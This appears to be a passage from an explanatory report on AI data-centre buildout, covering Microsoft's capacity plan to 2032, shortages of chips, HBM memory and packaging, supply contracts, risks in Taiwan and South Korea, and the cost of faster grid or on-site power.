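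The regret is understandable, since the pause probably made Microsoft's shortage deeper and longer. But Microsoft would most likely have been short of capacity anyway, as Amazon and Google were. In early 2026 Microsoft was adding a gigawatt a quarter, and at that pace the 1.5 gigawatts the pause affected is four or five months of construction.

### The plan for 2032

By October 2025 Microsoft no longer expected the growth of its spending to moderate. It forecast an increase, RTÉ reported, and planned to roughly double its data centre footprint in two years. On 10 September 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that Microsoft intends to expand from about 12 gigawatts of capacity to more than 38 by 2032. Insider Monkey's *Microsoft (MSFT) Reportedly Plans a Vast Data Center Expansion* (2026) gives the same totals and credits them to Reuters. IT之家's *消息称微软计划用时6年将数据中心容量提升超200%*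 (2026) puts the AI part of the 2032 total at 12 to 13 gigawatts.

| Use | September 2026 | Plan for 2032 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | About 2 GW (a sixth) | 12–13 GW (a third) | About sixfold |
| Everything else | About 10 GW | About 25 GW | About 2.5-fold |
| Total | About 12 GW | More than 38 GW | More than threefold |

The plan requires about 26 more gigawatts over roughly six years, or a little over 4 a year. Microsoft was already adding capacity at almost that rate in the first half of 2026, so the plan mainly commits it to keeping up the pace for six years, with a growing share for AI.

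The totals include owned and leased data centres but not capacity rented from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI accelerators, so they understate the AI computing Microsoft can use. Even so, two thirds of the 2032 capacity would run equipment other than AI accelerators. Alistair Speirs, who works on Azure's infrastructure, told Bloomberg that new AI tools also rely increasingly on ordinary processors. A new group of data centres near Atlanta, called East US 3, will mostly hold such processors. 李 reports that Microsoft expects it to grow from about 300 megawatts this year to more than a gigawatt.

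This mix protects Microsoft if demand shifts from AI chips to ordinary servers, but less so if demand for AI falls generally, because the same AI tools use both. The plan does not commit Microsoft to building all 38 gigawatts. Bloomberg's sources said it could change with customers' preferences and technology, which is consistent with the rule for the later years.

### Building ahead or holding back

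Google's Sundar Pichai gave the best-known argument for building ahead in July 2024. He told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and that Google could find other uses for infrastructure it didn't need. In the rule's terms, he was saying that Cu is much larger than Co. Amazon's Andy Jassy relies more on contracts, citing commitments such as OpenAI's $100 billion and customers who have reserved chips before Amazon can deliver them.

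Pichai's argument depends on Google's own products being able to absorb a surplus. They could absorb a modest one, but perhaps not one of many gigawatts. Jassy's argument depends on customers being able to pay. A contract moves the risk of weak demand from Amazon to the customer, but the risk returns to Amazon if the customer runs out of money.

Those who favour restraint can point to earlier booms. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and about a quarter of American railway companies went bankrupt in the following years. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew about twelvefold a year. Traffic was in fact roughly doubling each year. Better optical equipment made the surplus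 worse by greatly increasing the amount of data each fibre could carry.

Railways and fibre were still useful after the investors had lost their money, and later owners bought them cheaply. Land, grid connections and data centre buildings could also be useful to later owners, but accelerators that stand idle for five years could not. History therefore gives more reason for caution about buying chips, and about borrowing to buy them, than about building data centres and connecting them to power.

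Efficiency gains are another reason to build cautiously. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that competitive AI could run on fewer resources than many people had thought. Around the same time Nadella predicted that so much building would lower the price of computing, and The Decoder suggested that these developments might have influenced Microsoft's pause. If prices had fallen, a company that waited could have leased other companies' surplus cheaply. Microsoft has since made its own systems several times more efficient and is still short of capacity, so cheaper computing seems to have created more demand for machines than it removed. That may not continue, because once a task is cheap enough for everyone who wants it, further savings only free up machines.

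Concentrated demand worries both the leading builders and those that copy them, and it is the easiest of the risks to measure. Microsoft's backlog grew 84% in the year to June 2026, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. In October 2025 Nadella said that Microsoft did not want a business that depended on demand for a single kind of service in the long run. He told CNN in July 2026 that the AI boom would end badly unless AI raised economic output (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*).

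On this evidence, the case for building ahead is stronger for land, power and building shells than for chips, at least for a company that can fund it from its own earnings. Buying too many chips costs about as much as buying too few, so a provider without signed customers has little reason to buy more than its middle forecast of demand requires.

### How Microsoft would slow down

On the July 2026 call, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein Research, asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. Hood answered that most of the spending goes on processors, which have fairly short lead times, so "you just slow down" if demand changes. Land and buildings, she said, are a smaller part of the cost, and Microsoft can change the timing of much of that work. She added that Microsoft has many kinds of customers and its own applications to fill spare capacity, and that it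 can "late bind" the more expensive components, meaning it can wait to commit to them.

The part about processors is sound, but slowing down takes time. Microsoft spent about $34 billion on short-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if it could not cancel orders placed up to nine months ahead, about $100 billion of equipment would still arrive after Hood decided to stop buying. Suppliers can insist on firm orders in a shortage, so Microsoft may be least able to cut spending quickly when it is buying most.

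Contracts cover some of this risk. Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft bought processors to match the length of customers' contracts. Yet Microsoft's backlog had an average duration of 2.3 years in June 2026, while Amazon expects its servers to last five or six. The comparison is imperfect because the backlog includes office software, and Microsoft's largest AI contracts may run longer. But if a typical chip did have only 2.3 years of contracted work, Microsoft would need new customers for more than half the chip's life.

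The 2025 pause supports Hood's claim that Microsoft can stop construction quickly, but it also shows that a company can freeze a site in weeks and then need years to make up the lost time. Leases are less flexible. Hood has said that some last up to 20 years, and Microsoft kept its binding leases through the pause. The accounting change of July 2026 makes these commitments look smaller than they are, because it leaves more of the leases out of capital expenditure.

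Her point about varied customers holds if one industry or one developer cuts back. It is weaker if people lose confidence in AI generally, because demand from Azure's customers, demand from OpenAI and demand for Copilot would all fall together. Using idle machines for Copilot would help only if people paid for the extra use.

Microsoft can also slow down by taking less capacity from neoclouds, an option Hood did not mention in that answer. In November 2026 it declined an option with the neocloud Nscale for a large expansion in Texas (Scott, 2026). Two days later, EconoTimes (2026) cited reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with such companies. Taking less capacity protects Microsoft partly by moving the risk to its suppliers. CoreWeave, for instance, got 71% of its revenue from Microsoft in late 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

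Microsoft may have declined the option because it objected to the price or doubted that the capacity would arrive on time, so the decision does not show that demand has weakened. In a cutback of the kind Hood described, Microsoft would cut options and new processor orders first and keep building its own shells, but in 2025 work on the shells was among the first things it stopped.

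## Securing chips and memory

Delaying purchase commitments is risky when suppliers sell out years ahead. By October 2026 Samsung had sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it expects to make in 2027, and its rival SK hynix described its own output as effectively sold out through 2029.

### From wafer to finished module

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. TSMC prints circuits on it layer by layer, which takes months for its newest, or leading-edge, processes. The industry names these processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more circuitry into the same area. The printing machines can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, so a larger accelerator must combine several chips.

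SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack eight or twelve chips of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, on a base chip that passes data in and out. TSMC then uses an advanced packaging method it calls CoWoS to set the processors and HBM stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring.

In 2023 the main bottleneck was packaging. Orders for Nvidia's H100 accelerator jumped after ChatGPT's release. TSMC could make the processors but had too few CoWoS lines to package them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the company could meet about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and expected the problem to ease in about 18 months. TSMC expanded quickly, but demand kept growing. In July 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*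 (2026) that packaging was so tight "that now it limits my customers' growth".

New packaging lines also supply fewer accelerators than they used to, because accelerators are getting bigger. TSMC now packages modules five times the size of the largest area its machines can print at once, and it is developing versions of nine and fourteen times, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October call. If the wiring layer is made on a round 300-millimetre wafer, each wafer holds about 12 square pieces of the five-times size, but only 5 of the nine-times size. Each larger module does more computing, but the wafer's usable area falls by a quarter (from 12 × 5 = 60 to 5 × 9 = 45 times the printable area), because larger squares leave more of the circle unused. TSMC is developing packaging on rectangular panels, partly to control the cost of this wasted area.

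Intel offers a competing packaging method, EMIB-T, which TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed in July. TSMC earns far more from wafers than from packaging, so it gains if another company packages TSMC-made chips. But Intel was also short of packaging capacity in the autumn, so it can't relieve much of the shortage yet.

### How TSMC divides its wafers

Wafers were also in short supply. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

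TSMC works out with its customers how many wafers each will get. Wei rejects raising prices until demand falls to match supply, and said in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase. Offering more money is therefore an unreliable way to get more wafers, at least in the short run.

TSMC does not assume that its customers will need all the chips they order. Wei said he believed that each customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since every chief executive plans aggressively. TSMC checks the progress of data centres so that its chips do not end up in storage, and by October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites. Wei said the cloud providers were well prepared. A provider that can show finished halls with power is probably in a better position to ask for more wafers, although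 Wei did not say that TSMC gives fewer to a company whose buildings are late.

### Why memory ran short

HBM uses much more factory capacity than ordinary memory. Micron said in 2024 that HBM then took about three times as many wafers as standard server memory for the same amount of data. HBM chips are larger because they need room for vertical connections, and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. The ratio is likely to rise. Samsung told analysts in October that its next two generations of HBM will have larger chips and more metal wiring steps, which will limit supply, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

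Suppose a memory maker processes 100 wafers a week, and each yields one unit of ordinary memory. If it moves 20 wafers to HBM, and each unit of HBM takes three wafers, it gets fewer than 7 units of HBM and loses 20 units of ordinary memory. Total output falls to about 87 units, although the factory still processes 100 wafers. PC makers, phone makers and buyers of ordinary servers then compete for the remaining 80 units of ordinary memory.

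Prices rose quickly as a result. SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties in the third quarter of 2026, after a similar rise in the second, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). The two rises compound to more than 60% in six months, though part of the increase reflects a shift towards HBM4, the newest and most expensive generation on sale.

The memory maker SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung's chip business earned 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion (Xinhua, 2026, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*). Together, the two companies' chip profits for the quarter were about $142 billion, two thirds of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on all their long-lived assets in the same three months.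 The cloud providers paid only part of this, since memory makers also sell to many other customers.

HBM is no longer memory makers' most profitable product. SK hynix expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that ordinary DRAM currently earns more. Memory makers therefore have a reason to keep using wafers for ordinary DRAM, and HBM buyers have to pay enough to make them switch.

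Some accelerator designers are using less memory per accelerator. The press has reported that Nvidia is replacing some twelve-layer HBM4 stacks with eight-layer ones. SK hynix did not name the customer, but called the change a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply. A maker can turn 2,400 DRAM chips into 200 twelve-layer stacks or 300 eight-layer ones. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough for 25 accelerators with twelve-layer stacks or 37 with eight-layer stacks, though the latter have a third less memory each unless each DRAM chip holds more. The additional stacks also need more base chips and assembly work, so the change shifts some of the demand to other production steps.

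Samsung expects the shortage to continue in 2028, and SK hynix expects it to last through 2030. Both companies gain if buyers believe these forecasts and sign contracts early. SK hynix says it is sold out through 2029, but that includes volumes it is still negotiating, and signed contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It also says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, but some of them have probably asked Samsung and Micron to fill the same orders.

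SK hynix cites research that cloud providers' approved power will more than double in 2027, while it expects the industry to sell only about 25% more DRAM that year. On those figures, memory could remain the binding constraint in 2027, contrary to the vendor forecast that electricity would become the constraint. But approved power can take years to arrive, and the supply of memory to data centres can grow faster than total output. For example, if data centres now use 40 of every 100 units (an invented share), and output rises to 125 while everyone else still uses 60, data centres get 65, an increase of 63%.

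### Why new plants take years

Memory makers entered the AI boom after a bad 2023, when prices collapsed, SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won and Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion. Both companies cut production and had little reason to start large new plants.

To build a chip factory, a company has to put up the shell, fit out a clean room, install the tools and then tune hundreds of process steps until enough of the chips work. SK hynix decided in April 2024 to make its M15X plant a DRAM factory and expects it to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, about two years and eight months after the decision. Equipment shortages can add further delay. In October, TSMC's finance chief described the supply of equipment as tight, although the company had arranged its own well ahead.

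The table shows when some of the new capacity should arrive.

| Plant or process | Product | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, South Korea | HBM4 | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| TSMC, Tainan | 3-nanometre chips | Volume production in the first half of 2027 |
| TSMC, second Arizona plant | 3-nanometre chips | Volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, additional Tainan plant | 3-nanometre chips | Volume production in the first half of 2028 |
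| TSMC, second Japanese plant | 3-nanometre chips | Volume production in 2028 |
| TSMC A14 | The generation after 2-nanometre | Volume production in 2028 |

Another plant for an existing process can open much sooner than the more than five years that Wei often cites for leading-edge capacity, because his figure includes developing the process. TSMC announced the additional Tainan plant in October 2026, no more than 21 months before it should start production. The company is also converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, which needs no new building.

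When a new chipmaking process enters volume production, its output is still well short of full supply. TSMC began volume production on its 2-nanometre process in late 2025, and three quarters later the process provided only 8% of the company's wafer revenue. TSMC expects to more than double 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

SK hynix will build the shells of new plants early but open the clean rooms in stages and install tools as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This protects the company against a glut and shortens the wait for new supply if demand stays strong. But an announced plant is a weak guide to future output, because SK hynix can leave much of it empty.

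### Paying more for the same capacity

At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year (CRN, *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*). In July it raised the figure to $220 billion, an increase Andy Jassy attributed to the cost of memory (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Amazon did not change its target of doubling its power capacity by the end of 2027 (Fierce Network, 2026, *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*).

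Amazon has not published how it split its original budget, but suppose it had $30 billion for memory and $170 billion for everything else. If memory prices rise by two thirds, the same memory costs $50 billion, so Amazon spends $220 billion, or 10% more, for the same machines. If it had kept to $200 billion and cut every purchase in proportion, it could have built only 91% of its plan. The target is measured in power rather than servers, so it doesn't prove that Amazon's server orders stayed the same, but Jassy gave no other reason for the increase.

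The effect is slightly larger in Microsoft's April plan. Higher component prices accounted for $25 billion of the planned $190 billion, raising the total by 15% from $165 billion. On the same call, Microsoft forecast that its capital expenditure would grow from $31.9 billion in one quarter to just over $40 billion in the next. Component prices would account for about $5 billion of that increase, so more than half of it would add no equipment. Microsoft has since lowered the annual total for other reasons, so the April split is only a rough guide to its current plan.

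More spending across the industry may not buy any extra supply until new plants open. Suppose memory makers can supply 100 units, and two providers each buy 50 at $1 billion a unit. Both decide they need 60 and bid the price up to $1.2 billion. Their combined spending rises from $100 billion to $120 billion, but they still share 100 units, so one can get 60 only if the other accepts 40. Estimates of new capacity based on capital expenditure therefore need to adjust for price changes.

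### Agents and ordinary processors

Agents are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, such as searching a database or running a program. The model runs on accelerators, but most of the tools run on ordinary processors (CPUs). If a coding agent spends 30 seconds writing a change and the tests then run for ten minutes, most of the customer's wait is for work done on the CPU. Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and learns from the results. Each attempt may need its own CPU and memory.

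Millward reported in July that Jassy gave reinforcement learning and agents' use of tools as reasons for the growth of Amazon's ordinary cloud business. Microsoft is expanding the supply of its Cobalt CPU, which it already uses in nearly half of its data centre regions. SK hynix's shipments of standard server memory grew by more than 40% in the third quarter.

CPUs share factory capacity with GPUs and cloud providers' custom chips. Wei said that all three use the same kind of leading-edge technology at TSMC, and that the company works with customers to balance the number of wafers each type gets. CPUs also need ordinary DRAM, which was already scarce because of HBM. A provider that buys more accelerators to run agents may therefore lack the CPUs and memory to use them fully.

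### Contracts, deposits and second suppliers

Buyers secure memory mainly through long-term contracts. SK hynix has signed them with 14 customers, including the largest cloud providers. The contracts usually last five years and keep the price within an agreed range, and buyers put down deposits. Samsung has signed 10 large customers and is negotiating with 10 more, some of them makers of phones, cars and network equipment. It wants long-term contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity in 2030.

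The price range protects the buyer in a shortage and the seller in a glut. If the range is $80 to $120 and the market price rises to $150, the buyer saves $30 a unit. If the market price falls to $40, the buyer still pays $80, twice the market price. Memory prices have often moved that far within a few years.

Such a contract also makes it harder for Microsoft to slow down, as Amy Hood said it could. Microsoft's backlog lasts 2.3 years on average, less than half the length of a typical memory contract. Amazon's customer commitments may match memory contracts better, since Jassy said in July that customers usually commit to AI capacity for at least five years.

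When supply is short, buyers without contracts receive a smaller share of their orders than contract holders do. Suppose customers order 200 units and suppliers have only 100. If contract holders receive all 50 units they ordered, the other buyers must share the remaining 50. They ordered 150, so they get a third of what they asked for. This is a bigger problem for a small cloud company than for Microsoft or Google.

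Deposits help a memory maker tell firm orders from tentative ones. SK hynix says they ensure that purchase plans turn into orders. A provider with plenty of cash can use a deposit to show at little cost that it is serious, but this ties up money before the memory generates any revenue. A deposit also can't secure output from a plant that opens late.

Using several suppliers works better for HBM than for leading-edge wafers. Three companies make HBM, although an accelerator designer has to test each maker's stacks before using them. The choice of wafer manufacturers is much narrower, and Wei said that changing from one to another takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for capacity. Samsung expects its orders for 2-nanometre designs to more than double in 2026, but also expects demand for most of its newer processes to exceed its capacity.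 A second manufacturer is therefore worth having for chips due around 2030, but will do little to ease a shortage in 2027.

A large provider should probably sign long contracts for enough memory to meet the demand it is most sure of, and stay flexible about the rest. While memory is this scarce, it should order somewhat more than its middle forecast, because it can use any surplus in ordinary servers or, at current prices, sell it. Surplus HBM has fewer uses, because it works only in accelerators designed for it.

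### What providers' own chips relieve

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have reduced their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own accelerators, the TPU, Trainium and Maia. They don't pay Nvidia's profit margin on these chips, can fit them to their own software and have their own place in TSMC's planning. Amazon said early in 2026 that Trainium3 gave 40% better performance for the price than Trainium2. By July its chip business, including the Graviton CPU, was earning at a rate of more than $25 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each committed to several gigawatts of Trainium.

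When a cloud provider switches from Nvidia chips to its own, the total supply of wafers and memory stays the same. Trainium3 and Maia 200 are both made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and both need HBM. The industry gains computing capacity only if the new chip does more useful work per wafer or per stack of memory. The provider may gain more if it secures wafers that would have gone into Nvidia chips for other customers, but it then has to compete for them with Nvidia, one of TSMC's largest customers.

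Providers' own chips can also run short. Amazon expected customers to reserve nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by the middle of 2026. Even so, Jassy said in July that there was "a real chance" Amazon would sell Trainium to customers for use outside its cloud, and Google has already agreed to supply TPUs to some customers' own data centres. Such sales make sense even for a provider short of computing if the buyer has a building with power and the provider does not, because the chips go into use sooner and the provider still earns something from them.

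### Taiwan, South Korea and helium

TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or war would cut off Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft at the same time, so having several chip designers would not protect the supply. Taiwan's energy supply is vulnerable even without an attack, because the island imports almost all of its energy and keeps only about 11 days' supply of natural gas, its main fuel for electricity.

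Earthquakes are a more familiar danger, and TSMC handles them well. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours. That recovery depended on working power, ports and roads, so it is weak evidence of how TSMC would cope with a blockade.

TSMC is slowly expanding production outside Taiwan. It has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, including $100 billion added in July, and is considering sites in Texas. But over the next several years it plans 13 new leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad. Overseas plants cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to take three to four percentage points off its gross margin. Wafers made in Arizona still depend on Taiwan if they have to be packaged there, as Nvidia's first ones were in 2025. The new American packaging plants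 may therefore matter as much for supply security as the wafer plants.

If deliveries from Taiwan stopped, existing data centres would keep running, but they would soon use up the chips already in transit and stop growing. A provider could then add computing capacity only by improving its software and keeping old machines for longer. Holding a year's supply of accelerators as insurance would be very expensive, because the chips last only five or six years. It makes more sense to stockpile memory and CPUs, which fit more kinds of machine.

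Memory production is similarly concentrated in South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung have most of their DRAM plants. The plants use helium to cool wafers, and South Korea has bought much of its supply from Qatar, which exports it through the Strait of Hormuz. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so large stocks are hard to keep. By the autumn of 2026, the chipmakers' results showed no sign of a materials shortage. TSMC's third-quarter sales were above its forecast, and SK hynix shipped about 10% more DRAM that quarter than in the second, as it had planned.

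Chipmakers faced a similar loss in 2022, when Russia's invasion stopped production at two Ukrainian companies that had supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers that print circuits. The chipmakers avoided major stoppages by using their stocks and finding other suppliers. Helium would be harder to replace at short notice, so a cloud provider negotiating a five-year memory contract has good reason to ask where the memory maker gets its helium and how many weeks of production its stock would cover.

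## Securing electric power

In Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, getting from planning to a grid connection takes about seven years. Providers can wait, accept a connection that the grid operator may interrupt, or generate power on site.

### From application to energising

A developer first tells the local utility where the site is, how much power it needs and how fast its demand will grow. In the United States, requests for 50 megawatts or more increasingly face special rules. *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) uses that threshold to define a "large load". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, sent the order in June to PJM, which runs the grid across 13 eastern and midwestern states, including Virginia.

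Engineers then study how the new load would affect the network, checking whether lines and transformers would overheat, whether voltages would stay within limits and whether the system would recover from a fault. According to Song and colleagues, engineers usually compare the site's maximum draw at the yearly peak with the capacity not already committed. This comparison does not account for a site's ability to reduce its draw at the peak. In PJM the utility that owns the local lines does most of this work under its own procedures, and PJM checks that the resulting plan does not harm the wider grid.

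If there is too little spare capacity, the study lists the upgrades the site needs, such as a new substation or a heavier line. The developer and the utility sign an agreement on the schedule, how much power the site may draw and who pays. The utility then orders equipment, obtains permits and builds. The last step is energising, when the utility connects the site, tests how it behaves and lets its demand rise in stages.

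### Where the years go

Securing power takes about as long in Frankfurt and London as in Virginia, but only two and a half years in Dallas. The amount of planned building does not explain the difference, because Dallas has more than five times as much data centre capacity planned as operating, while Virginia has about three times as much and Frankfurt one and a half times. How quickly a region can approve and build power lines probably matters more. The wait in Dallas could grow as its planned projects start to compete for the same lines.

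Studies account for only part of the wait. PJM (2026) says it could shorten its own studies for new power plants and large loads from two years to one. Even if that took a full year off the wait in Virginia, the wait would only fall from seven years to six.

Electrical equipment can take years to arrive. The International Energy Agency found that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, and it put the wait for a large transformer at up to four years. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports multi-year backlogs for high-voltage circuit breakers, the central component of switchgear, and quoted waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. Utilities usually order equipment for a site only after signing the agreement, so these waits add to the time the studies take.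 A provider that uses the same electrical design at many sites can order its own transformers before it knows which site will need them.

Speculative requests make the studies slower and less accurate. A developer rarely knows which utility will be quickest, so it may apply to several. Landowners also apply in the hope of selling a site that already has power, and a first-come, first-served rule rewards early applications. PJM has no single queue for large loads. Utilities report the demand they expect, and PJM judges how much of it will materialise (PJM, 2026). ComEd, the Chicago utility, told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of extra demand by 2040, 6 gigawatts more than it had reported a year earlier.

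When developers competing for the same customer each request power, a utility can end up planning a line it doesn't need. Suppose a group of lines has 600 megawatts to spare, and three such developers each request 500. The utility studies the combined 1,500 megawatts and concludes that it needs a new line, which will take six years. Only one developer wins the customer, and its 500 megawatts would have fitted on the existing lines.

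Grid operators have tried using deposits to discourage speculative requests for power. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and takes up to $300,000 in deposits for its main large-load study. FERC accepted these terms partly for this reason, but $310,000 is roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. Proof of land, permits and finance is a better test of whether a project is serious. In 2025 Britain began giving priority to the projects that were most ready, and Germany and Texas followed in 2026. A 2025 Texas law also requires large customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state.

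### Ways round the wait

An ordinary, or firm, connection entitles a site to its full power at all times, so the utility has to finish the upgrades first. A flexible, or non-firm, connection lets the site start sooner on the existing lines if it accepts that the grid operator may cut its supply when those lines are full. SPP offers this service for up to seven years, a limit meant to push customers to complete the upgrades or secure the power plants that firm service requires. In PJM, a similar interim service lets data centres that share a connection with a power plant start before the upgrades are complete, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's briefing *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

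A Duke University analysis, which Song and colleagues cite, found that the US power system could supply another 76 gigawatts of demand, or 10% of its peak, if the new loads cut their yearly use by 0.25%. That equals about 22 hours at full power. The analysis counted spare capacity at power plants but not on particular power lines, so it can't show how often a given site would lose power.

Batteries can carry a site through a short power cut. Newkirk and colleagues model battery blocks that deliver 60 megawatts for four hours, and a 1-gigawatt site would need 17 of them to run for that long. They would be little help in a winter storm that strained the grid for two days. A training job can pause and resume later, at some cost, but inference customers expect an answer at once. A provider can move their work to another region only if it has idle machines there, and it often has none when computing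 capacity is short.

New gas turbines now take four to seven years to arrive, so on-site gas power, once the obvious fast option, is fast only for a provider that has already reserved turbines, can rent them or can use smaller engines. The site also needs a pipeline and an air permit. OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, uses on-site gas turbines for additional power. A 1-gigawatt site running at 80% load uses about 7 terawatt-hours a year, and generating that from gas would emit roughly 2.5 to 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

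Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They produce much less smog-forming pollution, but their carbon dioxide emissions are similar to those of an efficient gas plant. Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier, said in 2025 that it could power an entire data centre for Oracle within 90 days. The 90 days covers the equipment but not the time needed to bring in a large gas supply.

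Nuclear power is steady and emits almost no carbon dioxide, but few closed reactors are fit to restart. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, planned to restart about three years later. The last two large reactors completed in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. A contract with a distant reactor also does not shorten a data centre's wait for a grid connection, because the site still needs a line to the grid.

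The table compares the options. The gas and solar costs, and the build times behind them, come from Newkirk and colleagues.

| Option | Typical wait | Cost of power | Emissions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grid connection | 2.5 years in Dallas, 7 in Virginia or Frankfurt | Usually the lowest | Depends on the region's power plants | High |
| Flexible grid connection | Shorter, because it need not wait for every upgrade | Grid price, plus batteries or lost work | As the grid, and more if diesel generators cover the cuts | Cuts at peak times |
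| On-site gas turbines | 3–4 years, or longer if turbines come late | 25–30 cents per kWh for small plants, near grid prices for very large ones | About 350–550 kg of CO₂ per MWh | Good with spare turbines or diesel backup |
| Fuel cells | Months once gas is available | Generally above a large gas plant | CO₂ similar to an efficient gas plant | Good, since one small unit can fail alone |
| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | 21 cents per kWh at one Colorado site, 61 at a foggy Californian one | None in operation | Weak in long cloudy spells |
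| Restarted reactor | About 3 years | Usually above the market price | Almost none | High, apart from refuelling |
| New reactor | 10 years or more | High and hard to predict | Almost none | High, apart from refuelling |

Many sites will do best to start on gas generators or a flexible grid connection, then keep the generators as backup once firm power arrives. Developers have less choice in Ireland, where the grid operator has required new data centres of about 10 megawatts or more to provide their own generation, on site or nearby, since December 2025.

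### What faster power is worth

If power for the 1-gigawatt site that uses 7 terawatt-hours a year costs $50 more per megawatt-hour, the provider pays an extra $350 million a year. If the site earns $10 billion a year, the provider loses about $830 million in revenue for each month of delay. The revenue from opening one month sooner would therefore cover the extra cost of power for more than two years.

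The effect of a delay on profit depends on whether the provider has already bought its chips, which cost almost $6 billion a year per gigawatt. If the chips are in storage, the provider bears that cost during the delay and earns nothing from them. If it has practised late binding and not yet ordered them, it avoids that cost and loses only about $4 billion a year, or $350 million a month, before subtracting the costs of power, staff and the building. In that case, a month of delay costs about as much as a year of more expensive power.

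The extra $350 million a year adds up to $5.25 billion over 15 years, ignoring interest. That is worth paying for the provider with chips in storage if it can open at least about six months sooner, and for the provider without chips if it can open at least 15 months sooner. If a provider needs the expensive power only until a grid connection arrives, avoiding a much shorter delay justifies the extra cost.

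Newkirk and colleagues did a more thorough version of this comparison in November 2026. They modelled a training site with 100,000 GPUs, needing about 131 megawatts, at 4,317 places across the continental United States. At each place they designed gas turbines with diesel backup and two kinds of solar plant with batteries, and compared them with a grid connection. They then added the value of lost computing to the usual lifetime cost of power:

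speed-adjusted cost = (lifetime cost of power + value of computing lost before opening) ÷ lifetime energy delivered

They discounted all three quantities at 7% a year and valued computing at $2.40 per GPU-hour, a market rental price. They assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas takes about four, and a grid connection takes two and a half to five, depending on the state.

Before the adjustment, the grid was generally cheapest. After it, solar with batteries was cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in 15%. The cheapest solar design distributes direct current around the site, which saves equipment and cuts the cost of power by 18% on average. If gas plants took only three years, solar would be cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

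One of the study's Texas examples shows how opening a site sooner can justify more expensive power. Solar power in the west of the state costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, against about 5.5 cents from the grid in Houston. The study equates 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour with $570 million over the life of the site, so the gap costs about $2 billion. A year of lost computing costs $2.1 billion (100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40). Solar therefore roughly breaks even if it lets the site open one year sooner, and is clearly cheaper overall if it lets the site open two years sooner.

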